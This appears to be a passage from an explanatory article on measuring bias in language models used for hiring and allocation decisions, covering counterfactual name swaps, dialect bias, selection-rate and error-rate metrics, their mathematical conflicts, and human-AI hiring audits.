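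The normative scores need more caution, because a model can lose points for answers that reflect a different moral view. In one set, the model must choose the more harmful of two assumptions, for example that a man in a wheelchair failed to understand a discussion or that a man with a new briefcase did. Wang and colleagues count the first as worse because it matches a stereotype. A model that answers "equally harmful" may detect the stereotype but rate the harm differently. Wang and colleagues accept that users may reject some of these values, and advise against averaging the eight sets. The sets also leave out medicine, where a wrong answer could do the most damage.

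Newer models do not clearly do better. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) reports that on the harmful-assumption questions, GPT-5.6 had a DiffAware score of 17%, GLM-5.1 had 38% and Kimi-K2.6 had 42%. GPT-5.6 scored well below the 33% expected from guessing, so it probably answered "equally harmful" most of the time.

The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B the same questions under 22 combinations of prompt wording. Its DiffAware score ranged from 0.02 to 0.83 on the affirmative action questions. On the harmful-assumption questions it never exceeded 0.14, whereas *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* reports 0.43 for what appears to be the same model. Scores on the legal questions varied less, from 0.22 to 0.34. A single DiffAware score is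 therefore weak evidence about a model, though prompt wording is unlikely to explain the low legal scores.

Developers who train a model to ignore group swaps can use the same questions to check whether it still recognizes when the group should change the answer. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) does this with 698 questions that call for equal treatment and 1,121 that call for a difference, and scores the two kinds separately. A combined score could hide the fact that a model had learned to always answer "no difference".

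### Can a test change only the group?

Some scholars object to the idea behind the swap test. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that nobody can change a person's race while keeping everything else the same, because race affects what everything else means. Suppose an experimenter sends out two CVs that are identical except that one has a name common among Black Americans. Both list a high school diploma. American cities have long neglected schools in Black neighbourhoods, so an employer may not treat the two diplomas as equivalent credentials.

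*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) makes the argument about sex, using graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap vanished within departments, because women more often applied to departments with fewer places per applicant. The standard causal analysis treats choice of department as an effect of sex, and holds that choice fixed to see whether sex also affects admission directly.

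Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the link between men and mathematics is part of what sex means in society. They distinguish causing something from constituting it. August, for example, is part of summer in the northern hemisphere, not a cause of it. If the supposed effects of sex partly constitute it, an analyst who holds them fixed removes part of what the study was about.

This problem can arise when testing the hiring tool. If Danielle's CV says she chaired a women's engineering society, an evaluator who changes her name to Daniel can keep that line, which makes the CV odd, or change the society, which alters more than the name.

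Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends such experiments by arguing that they change a signal of race and not race itself. An experimenter who wants to know whether buyers pay more for authentic paintings can't turn a forgery into an original, but can label an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Likewise, a name on a CV is informative because employers normally take it as a sign of the applicant's race, and the test needs no theory of what race is.

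This reply works especially well for language models, which usually have no information about an applicant beyond the text. If swapping the name reliably changes the summary, the name caused the change, even if it did so by altering how the model interpreted the diploma.

In a later paper, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) answer a related defence, that experiments measure the effect of perceiving someone's race. They cite psychological research in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when they thought the person pushing was Black. They argue that perceiving race changes how people perceive the rest of the situation, so researchers have to state what they count as part of perceiving race. They object that researchers present choices about what counts as equal treatment as technical when they are moral, but they do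 not conclude that testing for discrimination is impossible.

In one of Weinberger's examples, an employer fires a man for being married to a man. The kind of discrimination this looks like depends on which woman he is compared with. A woman married to a man would have kept her job, so that comparison suggests sex discrimination. A woman married to a woman would also have been fired, so that comparison suggests discrimination by sexual orientation. An evaluator has to make the same choice of comparison when turning "John and his husband" into a sentence about Jane, and can make it without noticing by using software that automatically exchanges "husband" and "wife".

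*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to make these choices visible. It treats race as a summary of more specific traits, just as "red" summarises crimson and scarlet. The analyst lists which traits, such as names or schools, count as part of race in the test, so that other people can dispute the list, and then changes race by changing those traits.

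The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that experiments with CVs can provide evidence of discrimination, because most people agree that the applicants in them deserve equal treatment. Weinberger accepts that moral and social questions help determine what counts as a signal of race. So even if the objection is right, the swap test can still be used to measure differences, but calling those differences unfair takes a separate argument.

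### Prompts that never mention a group

Prompts that satisfy fairness through unawareness can still signal a group indirectly. A postcode may indicate race where neighbourhoods are segregated, and a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, suggests that the applicant is Black.

Dialect is the best-studied signal of this kind. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Nature, 2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted a method from research on language attitudes in which listeners judge speakers of different dialects. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a Standard American English translation. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They asked models what the writer was like and never mentioned race in the prompts.

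For a trait such as "intelligent", the strength of the association with African American English is the average over all pairs of

log [P(trait | African American English text) / P(trait | Standard American English text)],

where P is the probability that the model gives to the trait as the next word. The score is 0 if dialect makes no difference and negative if the model links the trait more with Standard American English. Hofmann and colleagues also ran the test on unpaired tweets, since people who speak different dialects often write about different things, and got consistent results.

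The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4. When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were asked directly about African Americans, their strongest associations were all positive traits, such as "brilliant". When these two models were given only text in African American English, their strongest associations with the speaker were all negative, such as "lazy". The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for Standard American English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English. Real courts would not decide a case on this evidence alone, so the figures show the direction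 of the bias but not its size in practice.

Training on human feedback improved only the models' explicit statements about African Americans. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the traits linked with African Americans rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which had this training, while that of the traits linked with African American English barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. Larger models likewise showed less open prejudice but more prejudice based on dialect. A general bias against nonstandard writing doesn't seem to explain the results, because tests with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text did not produce the same pattern.

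Those models are now old, but later ones show a similar bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-series model rate each tweet in the same pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models rated the tweets separately, all three rated the Standard American English versions as more articulate, with effect sizes of about 0.6 to 0.7 (0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large). When both versions appeared in one prompt, DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes grew by 52% on average. An evaluator who tests one CV at a time could therefore underestimate the bias of a hiring tool that ranks applicants against each other.

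Paid annotators wrote the Standard American English versions, which may be more polished than the original tweets, so some of the gap in "articulate" could reflect editing. Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse in side-by-side ratings, and they present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans by name without showing a tweet, whereas Kondapally and colleagues showed the tweet and added a label.

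Stating an identity and signalling it through dialect can have opposite effects. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, collected over 24,000 responses from two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. The models refused more often when users introduced themselves as Black. When the instruction imitated African American English or Singapore English, the models almost never refused, but their answers on sensitive topics were more negative. The study used only one artificial wording for each dialect, beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this" for African American English, so the effect may be specific to those phrases. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't assume that a test with stated identities covers dialect.

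When a system relies on fairness through unawareness, the evaluator therefore still has reason to look for other signals of group membership and test those. For dialect, the evaluator can have fluent speakers rewrite a sample of prompts, then compare the outputs. For postcodes and schools, they can swap in others that suggest a different group but are equivalent for the task.

### Stating the justified differences in advance

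Before running any swap, an auditor can write down for each kind of prompt whether the answer should change, in what respect, and why. The reason should be a fact about the case, a law or a stated policy. "Women usually prefer part-time work" is not an acceptable reason, because it is a guess about one person based on her group. Writing the reasons down first matters because people can find a reason for almost any gap once they have seen it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann similarly criticize researchers who seem to decide which effects count as effects of race based on which ones they consider wrong.

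| What changes in the prompt | Should the output change? | Reason | Faults to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's sex, in a question about cancer screening | Yes, in the tests recommended | Anatomy | Identical lists; one patient's symptoms taken less seriously |
| User's age, 15 or 40, in a question about buying alcohol | Yes | Legal age limit | Identical answers; a wrong age limit |
| Applicant's name, in a request for job suggestions | No | The skills and interests are the same | Different jobs, or the same jobs in a different order |
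| Applicant's postcode, in a CV summary | No, unless the job requires living nearby | Distance from work | A different account of the same experience |
| Dialect of a cover letter | Only in a rating of formal writing, if the job needs it | Job requirement | Lower ratings for intelligence, honesty or experience |

The auditor then counts as faults both the differences that nobody justified in advance and the justified differences that did not appear. A justification applies only to the difference it names, so a good reason for recommending different cancer tests does not justify a curter reply to one group. A doctor should check the justifications that depend on medicine, and a lawyer should check those that depend on law. Where people disagree about whether a reason is valid, as they do about affirmative action, the auditor can report the result under each view.

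## How are allocational harms measured?

Measuring allocational harm requires the decisions themselves, each person's group and, for some measures, the true outcome, such as whether each applicant could do the job. A swap test can show that changing a name changed a summary, but not how many women missed an interview because of the tool. Bouchard rules out allocational harm where the inputs don't concern people, as with a tool that sorts invoices.

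The company still needs to know applicants' sex even if it hides this from the tool. It can ask on a separate form that isn't given to the tool, then match the answers to the decisions afterwards.

### Selection rates

The selection rate is the share of a group's members who receive the favourable decision. If Ŷ = 1 stands for that decision and G′ and G″ for two groups, evaluators compare the rates either by subtracting or by dividing:

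demographic parity difference = |P(Ŷ = 1 | G′) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G″)|

disparate impact ratio = P(Ŷ = 1 | G′) / P(Ŷ = 1 | G″)

When a tool shortlists 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women, the selection rates differ by 0.12 and their ratio is 0.60. If it shortlisted 92 men and 80 women, the difference would still be 0.12, but the ratio would be 0.87.

Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, from United States guidelines on employee selection, a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 is a warning sign. The denominator is the highest group's selection rate, as Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentFairBench*, a set of tests for hiring, lending and medical triage. Other tools let the user change the threshold or reference group, so an auditor should report both with the ratio.

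The ratio also depends on whether the evaluator counts selections or rejections. If a tool accepts 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.92, well above the four-fifths threshold. But the tool rejects 2% of the first group and 10% of the second, so it rejects the second group five times as often.

A ratio from a small sample is weak evidence. If a tool selects 40 of 100 people in one group and 28 of 100 in another, the ratio is 0.70. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten. Comparing more groups makes chance gaps larger. If six groups of 100 people all had the same 34% chance of selection, the highest and lowest rates would still differ by about 12 percentage points on average.

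Morla and colleagues found a version of this problem in their own work. In an early draft, they compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two identical runs, and took the ratio of about 2.4 as a sign of substantial disparity. They then proved that, with normally distributed noise, the ratio would be about 2.25 even if group had no effect on the scores, because six numbers usually cover a wider range than two. Comparing the spread across six groups with the spread across six repeated runs fixes this.

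Measuring only yes-or-no decisions can miss part of the harm. For loans, Morla and colleagues record both the approval decision and one of five interest-rate tiers, because a lender could approve two groups equally often but charge one higher interest.

### Error rates

Selection rates do not reflect who was qualified. Suppose a tool assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups. Group A has 50 qualified applicants, and the tool selects 40 people, 35 of them qualified. Group B has 40 qualified applicants, and the tool selects 28 people, all of them qualified. An evaluator can compare four error rates between the groups.

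| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Selected / all applicants | 40/100 = 0.40 | 28/100 = 0.28 |
| False negative rate | Qualified but rejected / all qualified | 15/50 = 0.30 | 12/40 = 0.30 |
| False omission rate | Qualified but rejected / all rejected | 15/60 = 0.25 | 12/72 = 0.17 |
| False positive rate | Unqualified but selected / all unqualified | 5/50 = 0.10 | 0/60 = 0 |
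| False discovery rate | Unqualified but selected / all selected | 5/40 = 0.125 | 0/28 = 0 |

The false negative rates are equal, so a qualified applicant has the same 70% chance of selection in either group. But the disparate impact ratio is 0.28/0.40, or 0.70, which is below the four-fifths threshold. Of the 12 extra places that went to group A, seven are due to its larger number of qualified applicants and five to the unqualified people the tool selected. The false omission rate is higher for group A, meaning that a rejected applicant from group A is more likely to have been qualified. The same decisions therefore look fair to both groups by false negative rate, unfair to group B by disparate impact ratio, and unfair to group A by false omission rate.

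True outcomes are hard to get. An employer learns how well the people it hired do the job, which is enough to calculate the false discovery rate. The other three error rates also require knowing which rejected applicants were qualified, and the employer could ask experts to assess a random sample of those applicants. If applicants are instead labeled qualified because past managers gave similar people good ratings, any bias in those ratings carries over into the labels used to measure errors.

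### Assistive and punitive decisions

Which error matters most depends on whether the decision helps or hurts the person. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester et al., 2018), a toolkit for auditing such decisions, calls the first kind assistive and the second punitive. When a city offers housing support to people at risk of homelessness, the decision is assistive. The main harm falls on people the city misses, so the evaluator compares false negative or false omission rates. When a housing inspection leads to a fine, the decision is punitive. The main harm falls on people the city targets by mistake, so the evaluator compares false positive or false discovery rates.

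Saleiro and colleagues applied this to a city's programme for preventing reoffending, which had places for 150 of about 400,000 people. The programme was assistive, but they considered the false negative rate unsuitable because there were so few places. About 17,600 people (4.4%) would reoffend within six months, so the city would miss at least 99% of them whomever it chose. They therefore used the false omission rate, which was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people, and counted the difference as a bias in the model.

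That conclusion is doubtful. Choosing 150 people hardly changes the make-up of those left out, so each group's false omission rate is almost the same as its overall rate of reoffending. Any other choice of 150 people would have produced nearly the same gap. Comparing places with need is more informative. The published percentages imply roughly 10 places for every 1,000 African Americans who would reoffend and 8 for every 1,000 white people who would.

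For a loan, "positive" can mean either approval or a prediction of default. A creditworthy applicant whom the bank refuses is a false negative under the first meaning and a false positive under the second. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, warn that this reversal often causes confusion. It also occurs in their own chapter, where the text defines the false positive rate as the share of good payers whom the score marks as bad, but the graph plots the share of defaulters who get a loan. An evaluator can avoid the problem by describing the error in full, for example as "refusing people who would have repaid".

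### Why the criteria conflict

In the worked example, the tool could also select 40 people from group B, but only by making another measure unequal. If it added the 12 qualified people it had rejected, group B's false negative rate would fall to zero while group A's stayed at 0.30. If it added 12 unqualified people instead, the false negative rates would stay equal, but 30% of the people selected from group B would be unqualified, compared with 12.5% for group A. Barocas and colleagues prove that selection rates and error rates can both be equal across groups only if the groups have the same share of qualified people or the decisions are unrelated to qualification.

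Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows a similar conflict between measures of error. Let p be a group's base rate, meaning the share of its members who are truly positive (here, qualified). Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of selected people who are truly positive. With FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

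If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose the tool selects four unqualified people from group B along with the 28 qualified ones. The false negative rate is now 0.30 in both groups, and the PPV is 0.875 in both (35/40 and 28/32), but the false positive rate is 0.10 in group A and 0.07 in group B. Selecting the four unqualified people also raises the disparate impact ratio to 0.80, which is just enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

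Chouldechova used the equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the two groups had equal PPVs and equal false negative rates, the equation would give a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

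Equalising the false positive rates while keeping the PPVs equal would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. Chouldechova suggests it may sometimes be better to give up equal PPVs, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. The base rates are also uncertain, because many offenders are never caught. In the FBI figures Chouldechova cites, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the data will exaggerate the difference between the groups.

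Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores that express probabilities. They consider calibration, which requires, for example, that about 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 turn out to be positive. They also require the average score to be the same in both groups among truly positive people, and likewise among truly negative people. All these conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

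A little algebra shows why. Let μ be a group's base rate, x the average score of its negative members and y the average score of its positive members. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so

(1 − μ)x + μy = μ, which gives x/(1 − y) = μ/(1 − μ).

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the conditions can all hold approximately only when a situation is close to one of these two cases. The result applies to human decision-makers as well as to software.

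The conflict can be large in practice. Barocas and colleagues examined the 2003 credit scores of about 174,000 Americans and assumed that a bad loan costs a lender six times what a good one earns. With profit-maximising cut-offs, the share of creditworthy applicants who got a loan was twice as high for Asian applicants as for Black applicants. With cut-offs that gave every racial group the same approval rate, the share of defaulters who got a loan was more than three times as high for Black applicants as for Asian applicants.

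An evaluator therefore has to choose a criterion and defend the choice. Bouchard recommends similar selection rates for screening job applicants but not for predicting disease, which may be more common in one group. Meeting the chosen criterion doesn't guarantee fairness. Barocas and colleagues describe a company that hires from two groups at the same selection rate, but chooses carefully among applicants from one and carelessly among those from the other. The carelessly chosen employees will probably do worse, which gives their group a bad record.

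### From scores to decisions

Many audits of language models compare the average scores a model gives to different groups of applicants, without examining any decisions based on those scores. But if a company has one vacancy, only the highest score matters. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) tested whether such comparisons predict who gets a place. They used ten open models from 2023 and 2024, ranging from TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, to a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion.

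In the résumé task, the team asked the models whether a candidate was a good fit for one of four jobs, and scored the candidate by the probability that the model gave to the answer "yes". GPT-3.5 had written six résumés for each job, some strong and some weak. The name on each résumé signalled one of eight combinations of race and sex. Each of the 1,800 simulated rounds had eight candidates, one from each group, and the candidates with the highest scores filled between one and five places.

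In the other task, the models graded English essays from 1 to 5. The writers were native speakers and students from ten places in Asia. The team ran 1,200 rounds of selection.

Cyberey and colleagues then checked how closely four bias measures tracked the gaps in selection, using white men and native speakers as the reference groups. One measure was the gap in average scores. Two others, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the earth mover's distance, measure how far apart the groups' whole distributions of scores are. For the last, the rank-biserial correlation, the evaluator pairs every candidate from one group with every candidate from the other and calculates

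RB = f − u,

where f is the share of pairs in which the first group's candidate scores higher and u is the share in which the other candidate does. The table gives the correlation of each measure with the gap in selection rates for all candidates and for qualified candidates only.

| Bias measure | Résumés, all | Résumés, qualified | Essays, all | Essays, qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
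| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

For résumés, the average score gap barely predicted the gap in selection rates, with a correlation between 0.13 and 0.19 for any number of places from one to five. An auditor who used it to choose the fairest model would often have chosen a more biased one. All the measures except the rank-biserial correlation also underestimated how badly white women fared.

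Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the results differed between the tasks because the scores were distributed differently. Most résumé scores were bunched near the top, but a few were very low. A very low score pulls down a group's average but doesn't affect who wins the place. The essay scores were more evenly spread, so averages worked better.

This is strong evidence against relying on average scores, but weaker evidence for the rank-biserial correlation. If each round had one candidate from each of two groups and a single place to fill, the gap in selection rates would equal the rank-biserial correlation by definition. Rounds with one candidate from each of eight groups are fairly close to that arrangement, so the two measures were already likely to correlate highly.

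The measure can fail when each group has several candidates. Suppose three people from one group score 9, 5 and 1, and three from another score 6, 5 and 4. Both groups average 5. If each person is compared with everyone in the other group, each group wins four of the nine comparisons and one is a tie, so the rank-biserial correlation is zero. Yet if there is only one place, it goes to the first group, whose best candidate scored 9. With five places, the second group has the advantage, because the only person left out is the member of the first group who scored 1.

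An evaluator who has the model's scores can measure allocational harm by simulating the real selection. The evaluator draws a pool of applicants of realistic size and make-up, fills the real number of places by the company's own rules, repeats this thousands of times, and compares selection rates between demographic groups.

The simulation should also use the kind of decision the tool will make. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 models 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, using names to signal race and gender. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored an average of 0.09 points higher than white claimants, and Asian claimants also scored slightly higher. When the models ranked requests side by side, Black claimants had no clear advantage, and Asian claimants placed an average of 0.067 positions below white claimants. These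 effects are small, but an auditor who tested only ratings would have got the direction wrong for Asian claimants if the tool ranked requests.

Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the requests differed only in the names, most models nearly always split the money equally, and the average gap by race was $36. When the requests also described different situations, the average gap was $121. Lukk suggests that the models may recognise the names-only version as a test of bias. Both figures ignore the direction of each model's gap, so noise makes them larger. The amounts are likely to vary more when the situations differ, so part of the increase may be due to chance.

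The reason people needed help had a much larger effect than their names. People whose need had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than people whose own choices had caused it. This resembles how people judge who deserves help, but Lukk does not assume that models should judge the same way.

A model's stated judgement of a person also poorly predicts how it will allocate something. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations rated how responsible kidney patients were for their condition and then decided who should get a kidney. Their ratings clearly distinguished degrees of responsibility. But reasoning models gave the kidney to the patient who had never engaged in harmful behaviour only 9.4% of the time, and other models 24.7% of the time, both far below the human rate. Many chose at random instead. In their written reasoning, the models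 usually acknowledged that a patient was responsible but disregarded this in order to treat patients equally.

### From recommendation to human decision

In many organisations the tool only recommends candidates and a person decides. That person can reduce the tool's bias or add to it. Suppose the tool recommends 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.70. If recruiters accept every man it recommends but turn down a quarter of the women, 21 women remain and the ratio falls to 0.53. If they instead ignore the tool in a quarter of cases and select 34% of each sex in those cases, the ratio rises to 0.77.

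Experiments suggest that people often follow biased advice. *BiasLab* (2026) cites one in which people chose among job candidates with help from a racially biased AI. They picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, whereas people without the AI chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. This is a good reason to doubt that a human reviewer will remove a tool's bias.

Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, had people select candidates from written biographies and let them use a model's predictions. Accurate models improved people's choices, but some models reduced bias in the final decisions and others increased it. The type of model also affected how closely people followed its predictions. An evaluator therefore can't infer the bias of the final decisions from the model's accuracy.

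Recommendations can also change how much evidence people require before they say yes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants who saw no recommendations applied a cautious standard. Recommendations shifted that standard without helping people tell the cases apart. Participants who knew more about the task distinguished the cases better, but their standard was no more stable. Putting an expert in charge may improve accuracy without protecting against this shift.

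Cyberey and colleagues cite Green and Chen's finding that risk scores changed people's decisions and worsened racial disparities. They also cite work suggesting that people rely on a model more when the subject is unfamiliar or the task seems objective.

Warning people about an AI tool's bias may help them make fairer decisions. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested this with parole decisions, showing people a visual explanation of the AI's possible ethnic bias at the moment they had to decide. The researchers also adjusted the historical data to separate the participants' own bias from bias already in the records. They concluded that the explanations made the joint human-AI decisions fairer.

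An organisation can measure how human reviewers affect outcomes in a live system by recording both the tool's recommendations and the reviewers' decisions, then calculating each group's selection rate under both. This shows whether reviewers narrow or widen the gap between groups, but not what they would have decided without the tool. To find that out, the organisation can withhold the recommendation in a random share of cases and compare the decisions with those made in the remaining cases.

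## What do hiring audits find, and what does the law require?

In a hiring audit, a researcher submits the same application under two names and records which applicant gets the interview. This is a swap test, as in counterfactual testing, but its output is a decision that matters for allocational harm.

Economists used this method on human employers long before anyone used it on language models. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented applications. Those with names common among white Americans received 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans. According to Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the gap was about 3.2 percentage points, over a callback rate of 6.5% for applications with names common among Black Americans.

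### What a matched pair can show

A hiring audit compares applications that differ only in the name. If applications with one name consistently do better, the employer or tool is treating otherwise identical applicants unequally. The audit doesn't measure how many people from each group would lose an interview in practice, because real applicants differ in more than their names.

Suppose the tool in the earlier example, which passes a swap test but penalises career breaks, rejects everyone who has had a break and shortlists 40% of the other applicants. If half of the women and a tenth of the men who apply have had a break, it shortlists 20% of women and 36% of men, a ratio of 0.56. Conversely, a tool that slightly favours men's names might shortlist both sexes at the same rate because the women who applied were better qualified.

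A gap between selection rates, such as callback rates, means little without the rates themselves. With a two-percentage-point gap, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.96 if the higher rate is 56%, but only 0.69 if it is 6.5%.

### Callbacks

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. For each advertisement they invented four pairs of candidates, which made 24,024 pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name common among white Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. The researchers prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

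Only pairs that received different answers affect the gap. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White-coded name got a "yes", c the number in which only the Black-coded name did, and N the number of pairs,

race gap = (b − c) / N.

For GPT-3.5-turbo (2023), b was 953 and c was 443, a gap of 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, in favour of White-coded names. Gao and colleagues note that this is larger than the 1.6-point gap within employers in a field experiment at 108 large companies. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) report in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that the overall gap in that experiment was 2.1 points, so the model was about as biased as the human recruiters.

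None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-coded names. Nine favoured Black-coded names, by 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points, although the two smallest gaps were no longer significant after a correction for testing many models. For gender, the team compared 48,048 pairs per model. The table gives some of the results in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the model favoured White-coded or male names.

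| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The largest race gap, 3.01 points, came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. It gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, compared with 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The gap implies that roughly 2,180 of those pairs favoured the Black-coded name and 1,460 the White-coded one. Many of these differences cancel out in the average, but they still affect individual applicants.

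Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to reduce bias first overcorrected and then moved models towards neutrality. The results for OpenAI's models fit this explanation, going from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14, but the audit did not test how training affects bias. The contrast between generations also depends on a single model from 2023. Llama-3.3-70B came out only four months after Llama-3.1-8B and had no significant race gap, so a model's age can't be the whole explanation.

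### Salaries

Keita and colleagues found gaps in the other direction when they asked models about pay. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés from a public collection and made twelve versions of each, a male and a female one for each of six racial or ethnic groups, without changing the candidate's qualifications or career history. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) estimated a salary for every version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert trained in fairness.

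The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The gap was smaller for the role with fairness training than for the ordinary recruiter in three models, and larger in the other two. Differences by race varied much more between models.

However, the male and female versions differed in more than gender. In the paper's example, "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)" is "understanding" and a "people manager", while "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)" is "technical" and a "technical lead". Keita and colleagues added these descriptions because people often describe women and men this way. But a technical lead may earn more than a people manager whatever their sex, so a gap between these versions isn't necessarily due to gender.

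To separate the two influences, the team also made versions of 300 of the résumés that paired the male name line (name, title and pronouns) with female-coded descriptions, and the female name line with male-coded descriptions. The table shows the percentage by which each change raised the salary estimate. GPT-3.5 is missing because OpenAI had retired it.

| Model | Male name line, recruiter | Male-coded descriptions, recruiter | Male name line, senior expert | Male-coded descriptions, senior expert |
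|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 (not significant) | 1.03 | −0.19 (not significant) | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek | 1.47 | 1.03 | 0.45 (not significant) | 1.51 |
| Llama | 1.33 | 2.34 | 1.99 | 1.68 |
| Mistral | 1.19 | 2.48 | 0.47 (not significant) | 2.85 |

The descriptions raised the estimate in all eight cases, but the name line raised it in only four. In those four, the name line accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. The range of 0.98% to 2.82% therefore overstates how much these models respond to gender alone. GPT-4o-mini showed no detectable response to gender alone.

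Keita and colleagues also asked the models to base the salary "on the name only", although the prompt still contained the whole résumé. The gap grew in eight of the ten combinations. The researchers treat this as a stress test because the instruction comes close to asking the model to guess from the name.

### Why the directions differ

The two audits conflict less than their headline results suggest. GPT-3.5, the only 2023 model in Gao and colleagues' audit, favoured men in both. Which gender newer models favour seems to depend on the outcome measured. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave women more callbacks than men, but in the recruiter role a DeepSeek model estimated a higher salary when the name line was male. An employer that used such a model for both tasks could interview more women than men but offer them less money. The audits used different prompts and possibly different versions of DeepSeek, so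 this comparison can't prove that the outcome caused the difference.

The surrounding text in a prompt can affect hiring bias more than the choice of model. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with simple tests in which an instruction not to discriminate removed nearly all bias. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points, despite the same instructions not to discriminate. Across all the tests, differences in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black or female candidates.

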